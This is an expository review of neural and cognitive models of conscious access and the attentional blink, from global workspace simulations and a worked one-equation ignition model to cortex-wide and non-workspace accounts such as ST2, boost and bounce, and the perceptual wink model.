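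The 2003 paper presents the experiment as a test of the model's prediction, whereas the thesis describes the ratings first and then introduces the model as a possible explanation. The difference may only be one of presentation, but the ratings may also have guided the model's design. If so, the match is weaker evidence for the model than a successful advance prediction would be. The 2003 paper also predicted that brain activity on single trials would fall into two groups, and the 2021 vowel experiment supported this for hearing.

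Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux proposed that the simulated state is the correlate of conscious access, and that in a larger network its sustained firing would allow the broadcast that the theory equates with access. The simulation models the competition to enter the workspace, but nothing in it receives a broadcast, because level D is the top level. Chateau-Laurent (2020), in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*, credits a 2008 model by Murray Shanahan with covering both the competition and the broadcast.

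### Spontaneous activity in the 2005 model

In the 2003 simulations, spontaneous activity mattered mainly in close cases. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) made it the main subject. Dehaene and Changeux used the same design of four levels with two columns each, and varied a current representing the chemical signals that deeper parts of the brain use to keep the cortex awake. They call the strength of this current the level of vigilance.

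A single column cannot ignite, because it fires only while the stimulus lasts. When long-range connections link the columns, a long enough stimulus triggers activity that continues for 200 to 300 milliseconds. The minimum stimulus duration depends on vigilance. The stimulus had to last more than 30 milliseconds with a vigilance current of 0.6 microamperes per square centimetre, but 15 milliseconds was enough at 0.8 and 5 milliseconds at 1.0. Well below 0.6, activity from even a long and intense stimulus stayed at the lowest level.

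The current lowers the threshold in at least two ways. It makes neurons respond more strongly to the same input, and it starts oscillations that repeatedly bring them close to firing. The network could still ignite without oscillations, at 0.6, but they help explain why the same stimulus has different effects. Most of 100 trials with a 15-millisecond stimulus close to the threshold produced a first burst as the signal climbed through the levels. A second burst, caused by top-down amplification, was either strong or missing. Dehaene and Changeux checked whether anything in the activity just before the stimulus predicted the outcome. Only the phase of the oscillation at the lowest level did so reliably, and the statistical evidence for that was modest (p < 0.045).

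As vigilance increases, the network begins to ignite without a stimulus. Activity then starts at level D and spreads downwards, the reverse of what happens with an external stimulus. These events are rare at moderate vigilance, but above about 1.2 microamperes they occur one after another. Nobody programmed their order or downward spread, so they count as results of the model more fully than the blocking of T2 does.

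To see how spontaneous ignition affects a stimulus, Dehaene and Changeux took a simulation in which one assembly, the set of neurons coding for one stimulus, had ignited by itself. They then reran it with only a pulse to a second assembly added. A pulse during the spontaneous ignition caused only a brief burst, mostly at levels A and B. Earlier or later pulses triggered ignition normally, and a pulse just before the spontaneous ignition even prevented it. Spontaneous activity therefore blocks stimuli when it causes ignition, although mild spontaneous activity helps weak stimuli.

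Dehaene and Changeux propose that this blocking explains inattentional blindness, but the simulation matches that effect less closely than it matches the attentional blink. The gorilla was in view for five seconds, whereas the published test of blocking uses a single ignition that lasts a fraction of a second. A stream of ignitions might block for longer, but the paper does not simulate somebody missing a long event. The viewers were also counting passes, whereas the network has no task. Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that laboratory studies set people a task, and suggest that spontaneous trains of thought can have the same effect. The network also cannot explain why viewers following the black team noticed the black gorilla more often, because it has only two assemblies and no way for one to resemble the other.

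They derived two predictions about inattentional blindness:

- Before the unnoticed stimulus appears, the distracting thought or object should strongly activate prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas. (The cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain.)
- The unnoticed stimulus should produce only a brief bottom-up response in specialised areas.

In 2005, one fMRI study directly supported the prediction of a brief bottom-up response. The prediction about earlier frontal and parietal activity was supported only by research on the attentional blink, where stronger activity in those areas during the first task was associated with more missed second targets. A stimulus evoked that activity, so the finding does not show that a spontaneous thought blocks perception.

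The model also behaves similarly to an older finding about how long a flash seems to last, although it was not designed to do so. Two observers in an experiment by Robert Efron judged all flashes shorter than about 130 milliseconds to be equally long, and judged longer ones accurately. The network's response has a fixed length for stimuli shorter than about 230 milliseconds and lasts as long as the stimulus for longer ones. The fixed length depends on a current that reduces the neurons' firing after sustained activity. When Dehaene and Changeux removed that current, ignition went on almost indefinitely, so they describe the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds as a consequence of their settings. They chose those settings by hand, as in 2003, and report no fit to human data. Their main results changed little when they replaced the oscillating neurons with neurons that fired at random, which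 suggests that the effects do not depend on the oscillation.

One result from the earlier experiments fits the model less well. To check the rating scale, Sergent and Dehaene had shown people masked number words for 14 to 86 milliseconds, without an attentional blink. The ratings formed a single group that moved up gradually as the word stayed on longer. In the 2005 network, stimuli near the threshold either ignite or fail, so one might naively expect two groups. Sergent and Dehaene proposed that longer exposure lets more of the word through, from a few features to single letters and then the whole word. This is plausible, but the network cannot reproduce it, because each stimulus has one assembly and cannot enter the workspace in part. The masked digits in the experiment by Del Cul and colleagues did produce two groups of ratings, so the stimulus or the way of varying the mask evidently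 matters.

Dehaene and Changeux hypothesize that ignition is conscious access, calling it a minimal but plausible mechanism for the sudden entry of a stimulus into conscious perception. They also link the spontaneous oscillations to wakefulness, a separate claim about being conscious at all.

### The router model

When two tasks overlap, people sometimes do the second one late instead of missing it. For example, if someone has to press one key for a tone and another for a letter that comes soon after, the second response is late but usually correct. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak, Dehaene and colleagues (2010) built a model to explain it, then tested whether the same model would also produce an attentional blink.

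The network is much larger than its predecessors, with about 21,000 neurons and 46 million connections, and it can respond to stimuli. It has two sensory pathways, such as one for sounds and one for images. Both lead to a "router", a group of neurons that connects each stimulus to the right response. A router neuron builds up activity until it reaches a threshold and triggers a burst in the motor neurons, but only while "task-setting" neurons support it. The task-setting neurons for the two tasks inhibit each other. After a response, feedback from the motor neurons resets the task just completed.

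When T2 arrives while T1 is still using the router, neurons in the upper part of T2's sensory pathway stay active and hold the stimulus in a short-lived memory. Once the response to T1 has occurred, the task-setting neurons for T2 become active and T2 can pass through the router. At short SOAs, each extra millisecond between the stimuli therefore shortens the second response time by about one millisecond, as it does in people, because T2 waits that much less. The network also reproduces the finding that making T2 harder to recognise does not delay the second response at short SOAs, because the extra perceptual work takes place during the wait.

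Part of this queue results directly from the design. Participants in these experiments are usually told to answer T1 first, and Zylberberg and colleagues included neurons that suppress the second task until the first response is made. Without these neurons, the network sometimes answered T2 first. They also gave each stimulus-response pair its own group of neurons, and either set the connection strengths within each group by hand or took them from earlier models of decision making. They did not fit the network to attentional blink data.

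To simulate the attentional blink, they left the network unchanged and added a mask to the stimuli, a 100-millisecond pulse to other sensory neurons immediately after T2. They called a trial "seen" if the network gave the correct response to T2 and "unseen" if it gave no response. At an SOA of 50 milliseconds, 49 per cent of trials were seen, 47 per cent were unseen, and the other 4 per cent were errors. At 500 milliseconds, 90 per cent were seen. The mask makes the memory of T2 fade sooner, so T2 is lost unless the network finishes processing T1 while enough of that memory remains to activate the router. On unseen trials, T1 had taken longer to process on average. The early sensory response to T2 differed only slightly between seen and unseen trials, while the router's response was almost all-or-none.

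Zylberberg and colleagues then changed T1 and kept the SOA at 50 milliseconds, with these results:

| First target | Correct responses to T2 | Average time to respond to T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 396 ms |
| 10% stronger | 76% | 318 ms |
| Followed by a mask | 26% | 869 ms |

In the router model, a stronger T1 makes the blink smaller because it frees the router earlier. People show the same tendency, missing T2 less often when a blank follows T1 instead of another item. If the two targets simply competed for the workspace, a stronger T1 should impair T2 more. Both accounts predict a dip in T2 accuracy, so the router model's success in reproducing the effect of T1 strength is more informative than the dip itself.

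The model does not produce lag-1 sparing, since T2 performance is very poor at the shortest SOA. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that people also show no sparing when the two targets involve different senses, as in these simulations. That is a fair defence of the result, but it does not explain the sparing seen in ordinary letter streams. They suggest that one task setting might let several targets through together, but they did not simulate this. They also say they did not intend a complete account of the attentional blink.

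Whether this counts as a model of access depends on what "seen" means. Zylberberg and colleagues use the word by convention for a correct response, but they also describe the lost T2 as escaping from consciousness and suggest that the P3 reflects the activity of the router system. Chateau-Laurent notes that the paper never explicitly mentions the workspace theory, although the router works as a central bottleneck with an all-or-none response. Chateau-Laurent also objects that the network can send information from one place to another only once per task and would need a new group of neurons for every new symbol. Human thought often uses the result of one step as the input to the next, and supporting this is one of the workspace's main functions in the theory.

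In the 2026 lecture, Dehaene still attributed the delay and the blink to a shared cause, explaining that while the first stimulus occupies the workspace, ignition of the second is either late or fails.

### Blink models based on software agents

Other researchers have simulated the attentional blink with a workspace, including Huang, Chella and Cangelosi in 2022. *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, by Madl and Franklin (2012), does so without simulated neurons. It uses LIDA, a general software architecture for artificial agents based partly on Baars's original version of the theory. Small programs called attention codelets look for particular kinds of content and gather it into "coalitions". The system broadcasts the content of the coalition with the highest activation to the rest of the agent. This process repeats in short cycles.

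In the simulated task, the agent sees a new picture every 107 milliseconds and has to report pictures of vehicles. One codelet looks for vehicles and another for distractors. A coalition's activation depends on the clarity of its content, how well it matches what the codelet is looking for, the codelet's past usefulness, random noise, and a signal that rises and falls after each target. At lag 1, the second target (T2) arrives while this signal is still high and joins the first (T1) in the same coalition, so the agent reports both. At lags 2 and 3, the signal is low, and a coalition of distractors formed while it was still high can then beat T2. By lag 4, the signal has recovered.

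Unlike the 2003 and 2010 networks, this model offers an explanation of lag-1 sparing in a single stream. But much of its timing comes from data that Madl and Franklin put in. They took the shape of the signal from recordings of a neuron in a monkey's locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline. These neurons fire more after a target and then go quiet for a while. Madl and Franklin did not fit the curve to human blink data, so the match still has some value, but the input already included a temporary dip in attention. The workspace contributes the competition between coalitions and the rule that only one wins each cycle.

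Madl and Franklin call their paper preliminary. They argue that the model can also explain seven other findings, such as the smaller blink when people report every item, but they simulated only the basic task. They define access as the broadcast, so whatever the system broadcasts counts as conscious and can be reported. The simulation can therefore show which pictures would win the competition, but it cannot test whether winning makes a person aware of them.

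## How few equations produce a threshold and ignition

The workspace simulations that model individual neurons contain between 960 and about 21,000 of them, but a single equation can produce a threshold and a sudden jump to lasting activity. The one-equation toy model below is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### One unit that ignites

Let x be the activity of a single unit, which could stand for a group of neurons. It changes according to

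τ × dx/dt = −x + w × H(x − θ) + I

where I is the input from a stimulus. The term −x makes activity leak away, at a speed set by the time constant τ, here 50 milliseconds. H is a step function, which equals 0 while x is below the threshold θ and 1 when x is above it. The unit therefore excites itself with strength w once its activity passes θ. Let w = 1 and θ = 0.6.

Without input, the unit is bistable. If x is below 0.6, it decays to 0, and if x is above 0.6, the feedback holds it at 1. An input of strength 1 raises a resting unit along the curve 1 − exp(−t/50), which reaches 0.6 after 50 × ln 2.5, or about 46 milliseconds. If the input stops after 30 milliseconds, x reaches only 0.45 and then decays to 0. If it lasts 50 milliseconds, x passes the threshold and settles at 1 after the input ends.

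If the signal from a digit continues until a mask cuts it off, the mask must arrive before 46 milliseconds to prevent ignition and keep the digit from leaving a lasting trace. People's average threshold in the masking experiment by Del Cul and colleagues was 44 milliseconds, but this match is not evidence for the model, because a τ of 25 would have given a threshold of 23.

The equation also reproduces several results from the 2005 network of Dehaene and Changeux. An input of strength I must last at least τ × ln(I / (I − θ)) to trigger ignition, which is 18 milliseconds for a strength of 2 and 69 milliseconds for a strength of 0.8. At 0.6 or below, no duration is long enough. A constant background input of 0.1, representing vigilance, shortens the minimum for a stimulus of strength 1 from 46 to 35 milliseconds. If w is only 0.5, activity dies away once the stimulus ends, as it did in their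 isolated column. These results follow from a threshold and strong enough feedback, so they provide little evidence about whether the feedback has to come from long-range neurons.

So far, the same input always has the same outcome. To add noise, let the starting value of x vary from trial to trial around 0, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of trials that ignite after an input of T milliseconds is then

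p(T) = Φ((0.4 × exp(T/50) − 1) / 0.2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 9 per cent at 30 milliseconds, 29 at 40, 67 at 50 and 95 at 60. About one trial in 700 starts above 0.6 and ignites without any stimulus, which is a false alarm.

At the threshold duration of 46 milliseconds, half the trials ignite. When the input stops, the values of x still form one cluster around 0.6. A hundred milliseconds later, no trial has x between 0.09 and 0.94. One trial has fallen from 0.59 to 0.08, and another has risen from 0.61 to 0.95.

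### Adding a second target

The model needs one more assumption to produce an attentional blink. The second target (T2) has its own unit with the same equation, and the ignition of the first target (T1) raises that unit's threshold by 0.8 × exp(−t/400), where t is the time in milliseconds since T1 ignited. A T2 of strength 1 that lasts 100 milliseconds brings its unit to a peak of 0.865. T2 fails to ignite its unit if the threshold is still above this peak when T2 ends, and the threshold stays above it for about 442 milliseconds after T1 ignites. Since T1 takes 46 milliseconds to ignite, T2 fails at SOAs of up to about 388 milliseconds (442 + 46 − 100).

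In a stream of ten items per second, with the T2 threshold also varying between trials by a standard deviation of 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Lag | Average threshold when T2 ends | Trials on which T2 ignites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | under 1% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 74% |
| 7 | 0.72 | 92% |

The model reproduces the dip and the recovery but not lag-1 sparing, because the loss is worst at lag 1. A modeller could delay the rise in threshold by 150 milliseconds, so that a T2 at lag 1 ignites before the rise begins. But the threshold would then rise to 1.4, above the level of 1 at which an ignited unit rests, and switch T2 off again. The model would need another rule to exempt units that have already ignited. Such additions mostly restate the finding they are supposed to explain.

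The toy model's blink also depends little on ignition. The T1 unit stays on indefinitely, while its effect on T2 fades independently of the unit's activity. Any after-effect of T1 that faded at the same rate would produce the same dip, and a published linear model of the blink has no ignition.

### Steep curves, bistability and bimodal activity

Discussions of ignition often conflate three properties that the toy model happens to have. A steep psychometric function is a property of the answers, bistability is a property of the system that produces them, and bimodality is a property of measurements of the system's activity across trials.

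Setting w to 0 gives the steep curve without bistability. The unit no longer excites itself, so its activity rises with the input and leaks away afterwards. The observer says "seen" if x passes 0.6 at any moment, which makes 0.6 a decision criterion, as in signal detection theory. In the bistable version, the feedback has no effect until x reaches 0.6, so x follows the same path up to that point in both versions. Both therefore give the same share of "seen" answers at every duration, and the same false alarms. Recording only "seen" and "unseen" answers would not distinguish the two versions, however steep the curve was. The steepness depends on the noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation changes the shares at 40 and 50 milliseconds from 29 and 67 per cent to 14 and 81, with or without feedback.

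The two versions differ after the input stops. A hundred milliseconds later, the standard deviation of the bistable unit's activity is about 0.26 for inputs of 30 milliseconds, 0.45 for 46 and 0.20 for 60, peaking at the threshold. Without feedback, all trials are back near 0 in a single cluster, and the variability only shrinks as the input gets longer. The threshold also depends more on the criterion without feedback. Moving the criterion from 0.6 to 0.5 shortens the threshold duration from 46 to 35 milliseconds. An observer who instead reads the bistable unit's late activity gives the same answers with any cut-off between 0.09 and 0.94.

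A test for bimodality needs a measure that can take intermediate values. Sergent and colleagues point out that the variability of answers in a two-choice task is, by construction, greatest when each answer is given 50 per cent of the time. The same is true of "seen" and "unseen" reports, which form two groups whatever process produced them.

Bistability does not guarantee a steep curve or two clusters of responses. When the starting value has a standard deviation of 0.6, the bistable unit ignites on 16 per cent of trials with no stimulus, 23 per cent at 16 milliseconds and 80 per cent at 66, which is a shallow rise. A long input ignites the unit on nearly every trial, which leaves mostly one cluster. The summed activity of many bistable units with different thresholds can also grow smoothly with the stimulus, so a recording of only the sum would show a graded response.

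Two clusters can also appear without bistability. If people's attention lapses on half of the trials and keeps the stimulus from reaching the unit, a unit without feedback will show one cluster for the lapses and another for the rest. A decision criterion can also produce two clusters further downstream, if people process a stimulus more after judging it present and this adds activity only on "seen" trials.

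Hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on where the system started, is a more direct sign of bistability. With w = 0.4, the toy unit cannot stay active without input, but it has two stable states under a steady input between 0.2 and 0.6. If the input rises slowly, the unit switches on at 0.6 and then stays on until the input has slowly fallen to 0.2.

*The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* describes this kind of history effect for faint line segments whose contrast went up or down in steps. It explains the effect with a single representation that either excites itself enough to stay above threshold or does not, without competition from another percept. In one experiment, people first saw the line repeatedly at the series' starting contrast, so that any active detectors would adapt and respond less. The line then disappeared more readily in descending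 series but did not appear more readily in ascending ones. This asymmetry fits the account, because only a visible line has above-threshold activity that can adapt. Hysteresis could also come from a habit of repeating one's last answer, but that habit alone would not obviously produce the asymmetry.

These distinctions also matter for the measures of ignition that researchers apply to language models.

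### What a single unit cannot broadcast

The toy unit ignites, but it has no workspace. It can register that a stimulus was present, but not that it was a 6. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) provides a way to describe what is missing. It treats a workspace as a group of nodes that receives activity from the rest of a network, transforms it and sends it back. One of its four proposed measures is the effective number of independent patterns that can go through this process.

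Kanai tested the measures on a simulated network of 64 nodes with a four-node workspace built into it. The workspace carried 3.84 patterns out of a possible 4. A hub of four densely connected nodes passed on almost as much total activity, but effectively as a single pattern (1.002). A unit with one variable can carry at most one pattern, however sharply it ignites.

Strong activity is therefore a poor substitute for organisation. In recordings from four macaques, deep anaesthesia roughly doubled the total strength of this two-way traffic in the candidate groups of four sites, but the match between the patterns the groups received and those they passed on became weaker. Kanai presents the recordings as a trial of the method, not as a test of the workspace theory.

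### Adding the anatomy of the cortex

The five-variable model that van Vugt and colleagues compared with their monkey recordings is only slightly larger than the toy model. Arranging its regions in a hierarchy is enough to reproduce the finding that weak stimuli fade at an earlier stage than stronger ones. The model's spontaneous ignitions are sudden, but they occur at different times on different trials, so averaging them misleadingly shows a gradual build-up. The monkeys' average prefrontal activity also rose gradually before a false alarm.

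Larger models replace the invented wiring with measured connections. Anatomists measure these by injecting a tracer into one area of a monkey's cortex. The tracer travels back along the axons to the cells that project there, and the share of labelled cells found in each other area indicates the strength of its connection to the injected area. *Inter-areal balanced amplification enhances signal propagation in a large-scale circuit model* (Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues, 2017) uses such data for 29 areas of the macaque cortex.

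Realistic wiring at first made it hard to send a signal up the hierarchy, a problem that had not appeared in small models. In a version that simulated average firing rates, a signal from V1 was about 10,000 times weaker by the time it reached the top. Slightly stronger long-range excitation made activity grow out of control, because about half of the connections between areas run back down the hierarchy and form loops. Joglekar and colleagues solved this by strengthening long-range excitation and local inhibition together, which improved transmission about a hundredfold.

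They then built a version with spiking neurons and gave V1 a 150-millisecond pulse of varying strength. Weak pulses activated only early visual areas. Stronger pulses also activated temporal areas, and parietal and prefrontal areas became active only at high strengths. The researchers had set out to study signal transmission and describe this resemblance to ignition as surprising.

The threshold in this model depended on both the feedback connections and the measured connection strengths. Without feedback, even strong pulses did not reach the prefrontal areas. When the researchers kept the same connections but shuffled their strengths, temporal, parietal and frontal areas all responded in much the same way, and the threshold effect disappeared. The hand-built hierarchies do not depend on measured strengths in this way. Joglekar and colleagues compare the network without feedback to preconscious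 processing, but removing every feedback connection is a far more drastic change than attending to something else.

This is a threshold, but bistability has not been proven. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) present a model that produces the late, sustained activity seen in experiments, which they note earlier models of this kind had not done. The model covers 40 areas, each with two excitatory groups of neurons and one inhibitory group. The connections between areas are based on tracer data. How strongly each area responds to excitation depends on its count of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where most excitatory signals arrive. The researchers had counts for 24 areas and estimated the rest from each area's place in the hierarchy.

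In the simulated task, V1 receives a weak current for 50 milliseconds. A trial counts as a hit if prefrontal area 9/46d then fires persistently at more than 15 spikes per second. The exact cut-off hardly matters, because activity in the frontal and parietal areas ends up at about 40 spikes per second on hits and 5 or fewer on misses. The share of hits rises with stimulus strength along a sigmoid. Across trials with the same stimulus, activity forms one cluster at first and splits into two at about 100 milliseconds. In the human vowel experiment, the split came at about 250 milliseconds. The model leaves out axonal delays, which may explain part of the difference.

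To find the mechanism, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced one area to two variables and found much the same arrangement of states as in the toy model. Without a stimulus, the reduced circuit has a low and a high stable state, with an unstable point between them. The stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb. When the stimulus ends, the low state returns, and activity falls or keeps rising depending on whether it has passed the unstable point. In the toy model, an input of strength 1 likewise leaves only the high state, and the unstable point is at 0.6. The same basic explanation of the threshold therefore applies to both the single equation and the 40-area model.

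The anatomy adds predictions about where ignition happens and what it requires. The researchers tuned the model to make area 9/46d bistable, but the wiring determined that about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, would ignite together. Tracer data do not show which receptors each connection uses or whether it targets excitatory or inhibitory neurons, so the researchers tried different combinations. Some produced no lasting activity, and others ignited the whole cortex, including V1. Lasting activity was confined to the association areas when forward connections relied mainly on fast AMPA receptors and targeted excitatory neurons, while backward connections used relatively more of the slow NMDA receptors and targeted both kinds of neuron.

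Only the successful settings implied that the share of NMDA receptors should fall from sensory to association areas. Receptor measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed this decline, with a correlation of −0.81 between NMDA share and hierarchical level. The model still ignited in the right areas when its receptor shares were adjusted to match these measurements. The prediction was not entirely new, because anatomical studies of the human brain had already reported such a decline, although research on working memory had suggested the opposite. It is still a much more demanding test than reproducing a sigmoid, because a toy model makes no prediction about receptors.

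The larger model also differs from the 2003 account, in which NMDA receptors carried all top-down signals and amplified activity at lower levels. In a test of one backward connection in the 2025 model, the peak AMPA current was more than five times the NMDA current. The model's association areas also have a net inhibitory effect on lower visual areas. This is hard to reconcile with the monkey recordings, in which V1 and V4 stayed slightly more active on hits. In van Vugt and colleagues' small model, that extra activity comes from excitatory feedback. Recording late activity in visual areas while blocking feedback could help determine whether the net effect of feedback is excitatory or inhibitory.

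Klatzmann and colleagues simulated only the detection of a single faint stimulus, so it is unknown whether their model would show masking or an attentional blink. They say that measurements of receptors at each type of connection could refute their mechanism without refuting the workspace theory. They also say that access without ignition, or ignition without access, would refute the theory, though the model could still be a correct account of how the activity arises.

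## Models of the attentional blink without a global workspace

In the workspace simulations, T2 fails because T1 still occupies the workspace. Most models of the attentional blink have no workspace, and experiments have not yet settled which of their explanations is right. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* (2025) still lists three possible causes: a delay in moving attention from T1 to T2, a bottleneck in working memory while people process T1, and suppression of the distractors after T1 that also affects T2. Other models attribute the blink to an unhelpful strategy or to fatigue in a perceptual detector.

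### An attentional boost that waits for memory

The simultaneous type, serial token (ST2) model, published by Bowman and Wyble in 2007, links attention to working memory. A "type" is what an item is, including, for a K, its shape, its colour and the fact that it is a letter. A "token" records that an item occurred and when it came relative to the others. The model must bind a target's type to a token to store the target in working memory.

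Several types can be active at once, but each new item in the stream weakens the activity of the one before. When a target becomes active enough, it triggers a burst of excitation called the blaster, which lasts about 50 milliseconds and strengthens all active types. A target followed immediately by another item usually needs this boost to be stored. Binding then begins and inhibits the blaster until binding is complete. T2 therefore gets no boost at lags 2 and 3, and its activity often fades before T1 is bound.

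At lag 1, T2 arrives in time to share T1's boost, and the model usually binds both targets to the same token, so it stores both but loses their order. People make the same mistake. In an experiment by Chun and Potter, participants got the order right only about 70 per cent of the time at lag 1, compared with 95 per cent by lag 3.

*A reciprocal relationship between bottom-up trace strength and the attentional blink bottleneck* (Bowman, Wyble and colleagues, 2008) compares the ST2 model with nine findings. One is that the blink shrinks when a blank follows T1. In ST2, an unmasked T1 has stronger activity, so it accumulates the activity needed for binding sooner. The router model of Zylberberg and colleagues also predicts a smaller blink after a stronger T1, so this finding does not specifically support a workspace.

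ST2 also reproduces the disappearance of the blink when T2 is the last item in the stream. Without a mask, T2's activity outlasts the binding of T1. When T2 survives during the blink, the model stores it late, which is consistent with brain recordings in which the P3 to such targets is delayed.

The original ST2 does not reproduce spreading of sparing. If three targets follow each other directly, people often report the third, although it is at lag 2, where they would normally miss it. In ST2, the binding of T1 has already shut off the blaster by then. Its successor, episodic ST2 (eSTST), weakens this suppression so that a run of targets can keep triggering the blaster. The weaker suppression also leads to more order errors and more missed repetitions of a letter.

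eSTST can also explain a stranger result. In the sequence T1, distractor, T2, T3, people tend to miss T2 but report T3. The activity of T2 eventually overcomes the suppression, but too late to help T2 itself, and T3 gets the benefit. According to *Target Cueing Provides Support for Target- and Resource-Based Models*, the boost in eSTST lasts 150 milliseconds and helps any target that arrives in that time, even after a distractor. This explains why people are spared at lag 2 when the stream runs at 50 milliseconds per item.

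### A pause in noradrenaline release

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2005) based their model on the locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus whose recordings Madl and Franklin used for their software agent. T1 makes the nucleus fire and release noradrenaline, which makes cortical neurons more responsive for about 150 milliseconds. Noradrenaline also inhibits the nucleus, so for a while it can hardly fire again. T2 benefits from the first release at lag 1 but from no release at lags 2 and 3.

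The model by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues produces the basic curve and lag-1 sparing with a mechanism that physiologists had already described. In the model, a stronger T1 should also make the blink worse, because it causes a stronger release and a longer pause. Bowman and colleagues rebuilt the model and simulated a blank after T1 by letting T1 last twice as long. This made the blink deeper and longer, whereas a blank after T1 makes it shallower in people. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness.

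The model also shows no spreading of sparing and no loss of T1 accuracy at lag 1. It makes no order errors because it does not represent order. Because noradrenaline acts throughout the cortex, the model predicts lag-1 sparing even when T2 appears in a different place from T1, but people show no sparing in that case.

Bowman and colleagues then added ST2's memory circuit and let it suppress the locus coeruleus while it stored T1. With this addition, a blank after T1 reduced the blink, but the model still did not produce spreading of sparing or the costs at lag 1. The change also removes much of what made the model distinctive, because the length of the blink now depends partly on how long the model takes to store T1.

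Bowman and Wyble chose the nine findings and also built ST2, so we would expect ST2 to do better on them. But they also report that ST2 fails to reproduce spreading of sparing, and the locus coeruleus model predicts the wrong direction for the effect of a stronger T1, which is an error however the models are scored.

### Distractors and too much control

*A Boost and Bounce Theory of Temporal Attention* (Olivers and Meeter, 2008) attributes the attentional blink to a fast filter that lets relevant items into working memory and keeps others out, and gives capacity limits no central role. A target triggers a brief boost, which comes slightly late and also strengthens the next item. If that item is a distractor, the filter responds with strong inhibition, the "bounce", which closes working memory to whatever comes next, including T2.

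Lag-1 sparing follows because a T2 right after T1 receives the boost before any distractor has triggered the bounce. Spreading of sparing also follows, since a run of targets contains no distractor. Olivers and Meeter also report a new experiment in which the blink was postponed, which is hard to explain if T1 simply uses up a limited resource.

The theory's main difficulty is evidence that the blink can occur without distractors. Nieuwenstein, Potter and Theeuwes found in 2009 that the blink followed a similar time course when a blank screen filled the whole interval between T1 and T2. Other experiments with blank intervals have found a smaller blink or none, so the evidence is mixed. But if the blink ever occurs with no distractor to inhibit, distractors cannot be its only cause.

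Taatgen, Juvina and colleagues also deny that the blink is a fixed limit. Their model in *Too much control can hurt* (2009) is based on threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking in which several streams of thought share the same mental resources. A control rule in the model stops the search for targets while T1 is entering memory. The task does not require this rule, and without it the model could report both targets. They predicted that an extra task, such as responding to a moving dot, would reduce the blink by interfering with the rule, and their experiment confirmed this.

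*An Individual Differences Approach to Temporal Integration and Order Reversals* describes related evidence that the attentional blink comes from a poor strategy, including the finding that some people have no blink. Those people could be using a different strategy. If a fixed bottleneck caused the blink, it would have to be absent or unusually fast in them.

### Competing memories in a patch of cortex

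*Is Attentional Blink a Byproduct of Neocortical Attractors?* simulates the detailed behaviour of neurons, unlike the models described so far, but it covers only a patch of cortex, without the hierarchy of areas in the workspace simulations. The network stores patterns as groups of neurons that excite one another. Once active, a pattern keeps itself going for a time and inhibits the others. Such a self-sustaining pattern is called an attractor.

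Each simulated trial presents 14 patterns, 100 milliseconds apart. Two are targets and the rest are distractors. The modellers raised the voltage of the targets' neurons to make the targets easier to activate, and lowered it for the distractors. A pattern counts as recognised if it becomes an active attractor. The second target (T2) sometimes goes unrecognised because other activity is suppressing it when it arrives. Making the targets more salient reduces the blink.

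The same simulation also reproduces a drug effect. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, strengthen inhibition through GABA-A receptors and lengthen the attentional blink in people who take them. When the modellers made this inhibition stronger and longer-lasting, the simulated blink also lasted longer. This result is more specific than the basic curve, although many models based on inhibition might share it.

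In an attractor network, neurons in an active pattern fire at a high rate, and the others hardly fire at all. After a pattern has been active, its neurons and synapses need time to recover. *Perceptual and memory functions in a cortex-inspired attractor network model* (Lansner, 2011) describes a network of this kind, which was not built specially for the blink and also completes partial patterns and alternates between competing ones. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* tests a related network on chips that imitate neurons, using pattern completion and the attentional blink as the two behaviours that the hardware must preserve.

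This is close to ignition on a small scale. Activity in the patch sustains itself, and a pattern is either active or not, but nothing broadcasts it to distant processors.

### A detector that tires

In *The perceptual wink model of non-switching attentional blink tasks*, Rusconi and Huber (2017) started from a different literature, on priming. Seeing a word briefly makes it easier to identify the same word immediately afterwards, but seeing it for longer can make this harder. Their existing model of priming explains the change by habituation, in which neurons respond less after they have been active for a while.

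They propose that the same thing happens to whatever marks an item as a target. If people are looking for letters among digits, T1 activates a "letter detector". At lag 1, the detector is still active, so T2 gets into memory easily. A little later, its activity has faded but the habituation remains, so T2 cannot activate it fully. The system still identifies T2 as, say, a K, but does not register that a K is a target, so it stores T2 only weakly. Rusconi and Huber call this a wink because one kind of perception fails while another continues.

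The model was tested against data from 30 students who looked for capital letters among small ones. The data were 40 probabilities, those of reporting both targets, only T1, only T2 or neither in each of ten conditions. With four free parameters, the model accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variance in these probabilities. Only 30 of them can vary independently, because the four in each condition add up to one, but that is still far more than the number of free parameters.

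The priming results are more informative than the overall fit. The model predicts that the item directly after T1 gets into memory, even if it is a distractor. If that distractor is a small version of T2, people should therefore report T2 more often. At lag 2 they did, by 17 percentage points. At lags 3 and 6, where the matching letter did not directly follow T1, it gave no reliable benefit.

In a second experiment, the same distractor appeared throughout the stream. Habituation should then weaken the response to it and make the targets easier to detect. Report of T2 rose from 50 to 72 per cent, and the model predicted this pattern using the parameters from the first experiment.

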